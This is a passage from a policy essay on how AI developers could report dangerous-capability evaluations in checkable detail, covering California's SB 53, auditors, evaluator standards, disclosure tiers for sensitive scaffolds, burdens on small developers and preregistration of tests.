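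Developers could also choose to make the list binding on themselves. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and allows the state's attorney general to seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. The RAISE Act has a similar provision. A company that wrote the ten items into its framework would therefore be legally required to report them. It could remove them later, but SB 53 would require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This approach wouldn't affect companies that never put the items in their frameworks.

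California's law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could matter more once reports contain precise answers, because a statement like "each attempt had 10 million tokens" can be checked against the logs, while "we tested the model thoroughly" is hard to prove false.

Any binding version would need exact definitions. In a comment on another proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks that, four years after it passed, still had no settled definition of the "critical" incidents companies must report. The same problem could arise with the terms "attempt" and "refusal". If a model fails, reads the error message and tries again in the same session, a regulator needs to know whether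 that counts as one attempt or two.

### Who could check the answers

A regulator has the clearest authority but may lack the staff. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a plan for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the agency's capacity. In Europe, a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports experts' call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

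Checking a report against the list takes much less work than running the tests. At the pace of the specialist in the BMJ Open trial, one person could check a report with 20 tests in about a week. That person would need access to the logs, because the report alone isn't enough to verify a stated budget.

Auditors could get that access, and six companies have already promised to hire them, but auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for outsiders to verify or disprove. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is much less settled than it is for hacking or virology tests, so she wants companies and outside investigators to produce more evidence before the focus turns to verification. For capability scores, the ten answers would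 give an auditor specific claims to compare with the records. The auditor's independence is a separate problem, because the company chooses and pays its auditor.

Evaluators have started to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1, which covers access to models, conflicts of interest, independence, methods and sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains how it applies the standard in its own assessments:

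- It states which evaluations it ran, with which scaffolds, tools and settings, and which model configurations it could use.
- It discloses whether the developer paid for the work, and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
- It lets developers point out confidential business information before publication, but not remove unfavourable findings.
- If it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

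AEF-1 overlaps with the list on the model variant, the scaffold and part of the budget. But it covers evaluators' own assessments and doesn't oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to describe their internal tests in the same way. Evaluators also don't have to join the forum.

The three kinds of checker would work best together. An evaluators' body has the technical knowledge to maintain the list, an auditor can compare the answers with the logs before release, and a regulator can penalise a company that refuses to supply missing information. Publishing the name of every late or incomplete report might achieve more than a larger fine that the regulator never imposes.

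### Details that could help an attacker

Some answers could make a dangerous model more useful to the wrong people. A detailed scaffold that doubles a model's success at writing exploits is close to a set of instructions for attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, has proposed sorting information about biological tests by who may see it. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* doesn't mention the ten-item list, but most of the items fit its tiers:

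| Tier | Who sees it | Matching information from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Methods and results on public benchmarks, the model tested, the human participants' expertise, the method of analysis |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers | Detailed methods of private tests, and the scaffold |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators or government agencies | Private test questions |

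So even an industry group cautious about disclosure would have developers publish most of the list for a public benchmark. The scaffold is the exception, and the Forum's advice on it is not entirely consistent. It wants developers to report the methods for public benchmarks "in full", yet it puts scaffolding in the trusted tier because publishing the details could help people misuse a model. In a footnote, it says many experts favour publication but there was no consensus. It suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent improving performance, or general principles such as the use of tools. The scaffold entry proposed earlier would require little more than that.

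The Forum also allows the right tier to depend on the result. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability. This is sensible because weak testing can miss an ability the model has, and outsiders need the details to notice. A report that a model can help build a weapon needs less evidence that the testers tried hard, and including the method carries more risk.

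For details that must stay secret, STREAM allows an attestation, which is a statement by an independent party that it has seen what the public report leaves out. A bare statement that someone has seen the scaffold tells readers nothing about whether two scores compare. A more useful attestation would read:

> [Developer] withheld its answer on [item] because [reason]. We saw the full answer and [the logs or other records] on [date]. The answer [covers the whole question, or leaves out these parts]. Compared with the set-up for [other model], the set-up it describes [is the same, or differs in a way that could or could not change which model scores higher]. [Developer] paid us [amount or nothing].

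An attester can write the sentence about the other model only if it has seen both set-ups. If OpenAI and Anthropic hire different firms, neither firm can say whether the two companies' scaffolds match. Comparisons would be easier if a few trusted organisations worked for many developers, but each would then hold secrets from several competitors.

Publishing results for individual tasks raises a similar conflict. Readers need them to calculate how much of a gap between two models is due to chance. SecureBio publishes only overall statistics, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train their models to do better on them. Replacing the task names with random numbers helps, but a developer that saved its model's answers might still work out which task was which. SecureBio could instead calculate the paired interval itself and publish only that. Readers couldn't then make other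 comparisons, but that seems acceptable if it keeps a private test useful.

SB 53 already lets a developer redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. If the ten items became compulsory in California, a developer that marked an item "withheld" would therefore have to give a reason, and an investigator could later see what it had withheld.

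### Delays and small developers

With ten items for each test, a model report with 20 tests would need 200 answers, many of them identical from one test to the next. At 15 minutes each, writing them would take 50 hours. The main burden would come from new measurements, such as a baseline from paid experts or runs of the model at several budgets. A reporting list doesn't require these, since "we have no human score because it would cost too much" is a valid answer. A run under a common protocol would also add significant work, but a developer can report all ten items without one.

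Developers usually have time to fill in the list before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months first. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Filling in the list during that period shouldn't delay a launch. If a late retest would cause a delay, a law could give developers another 30 days to publish the detailed tables. The record on clinical trial results suggests that such deadlines get missed, so developers should still publish the ten short answers when they release the model.

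Complying with several overlapping regimes could be a greater burden than completing the list itself. Maheshwari and colleagues offer a single report format meant to satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code, although it covers only risks from internal use. The need for such formats may grow. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

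The cost per report is about the same for a company with 50 employees as for one with 5,000, so it is a bigger burden for the smaller company. California and New York deal with this by requiring summaries of risk assessments only from developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Two weeks of one employee's time is a trivial expense for a company with that much revenue.

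The thresholds leave a gap, however, because smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, as California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53. A small developer with a very capable model should answer the same ten questions, but an outside tester or a public institute could run the costly parts for it. A public list also helps small companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy that the US government was keeping its rules for advanced models private.

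### Methods that change every month

A detailed checklist written into law may be out of date before it takes effect. If California had written one in early 2025, it would probably have omitted whether a model keeps its hidden reasoning between steps, which later mattered a lot on ARC-AGI-3. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's law for being hard to update. A state agency must recommend changes to some of the law's definitions every year, but those definitions determine which models and companies it covers, and only the legislature can adopt the changes. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

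The usual solution is to put the duty in the law and the details in a document that experts can revise. A New York State Senate bill from May 2026 would have the state's new office issue regulations, review them every year and update them as the science and the models change. The law could require developers to answer the questions in the current version of the reporting list. Each version would be dated, and developers would name the version they used in each report.

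The ten questions should change rarely so that reports from different years stay comparable, but the guidance on what counts as an answer could change every few months. For example, "What tools, memory and instructions did the model have?" would have been a good question in 2025 and still is. The guidance under it could have included retained reasoning as soon as someone showed that it mattered. A new question would have to meet the same rule for inclusion as the existing ones.

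### Fewer tests, or fewer published results

Requiring full details for every published test gives developers a reason to publish fewer tests. Suppose a company runs 12 biology tests and publishes vague results for all of them. If it had to give ten checkable answers with each published result, its lawyers might advise it to publish only the four that look best. It could also stop running some of the others to avoid awkward scores. Readers would then learn more about each published test but see a more flattering selection of results.

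There seems to be no direct evidence on how AI developers would react. The risk is real for optional tests, because a company's main legal exposure comes from what it writes down. It is smaller for tests that the company needs for its own safeguard decisions, or that customers and governments expect.

Attaching the duty to the tests rather than to the published results, as the 2007 law does with trials, would limit the damage. Before testing a new model, a developer would register each dangerous-capability test it planned to use as evidence about risk. Each entry could be one line with the test's name, the version and the date. The final report would then give a result for every entry or a reason for its absence. A company that registered 12 tests and reported results for four would have to explain the other eight.

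Registration wouldn't stop a developer from planning fewer tests. To prevent that, a regulator would need to require a minimum set of tests, or the developer would have to commit to one in its safety framework. SB 53 would make that commitment enforceable, but a cautious company might respond by promising very little. Requiring engineers to register every quick trial of a new hacking task would also reduce the informal testing that often turns up unexpected abilities. The duty to register should therefore cover only tests whose results support a claim about risk, and experiments that reveal a danger the planned tests missed.
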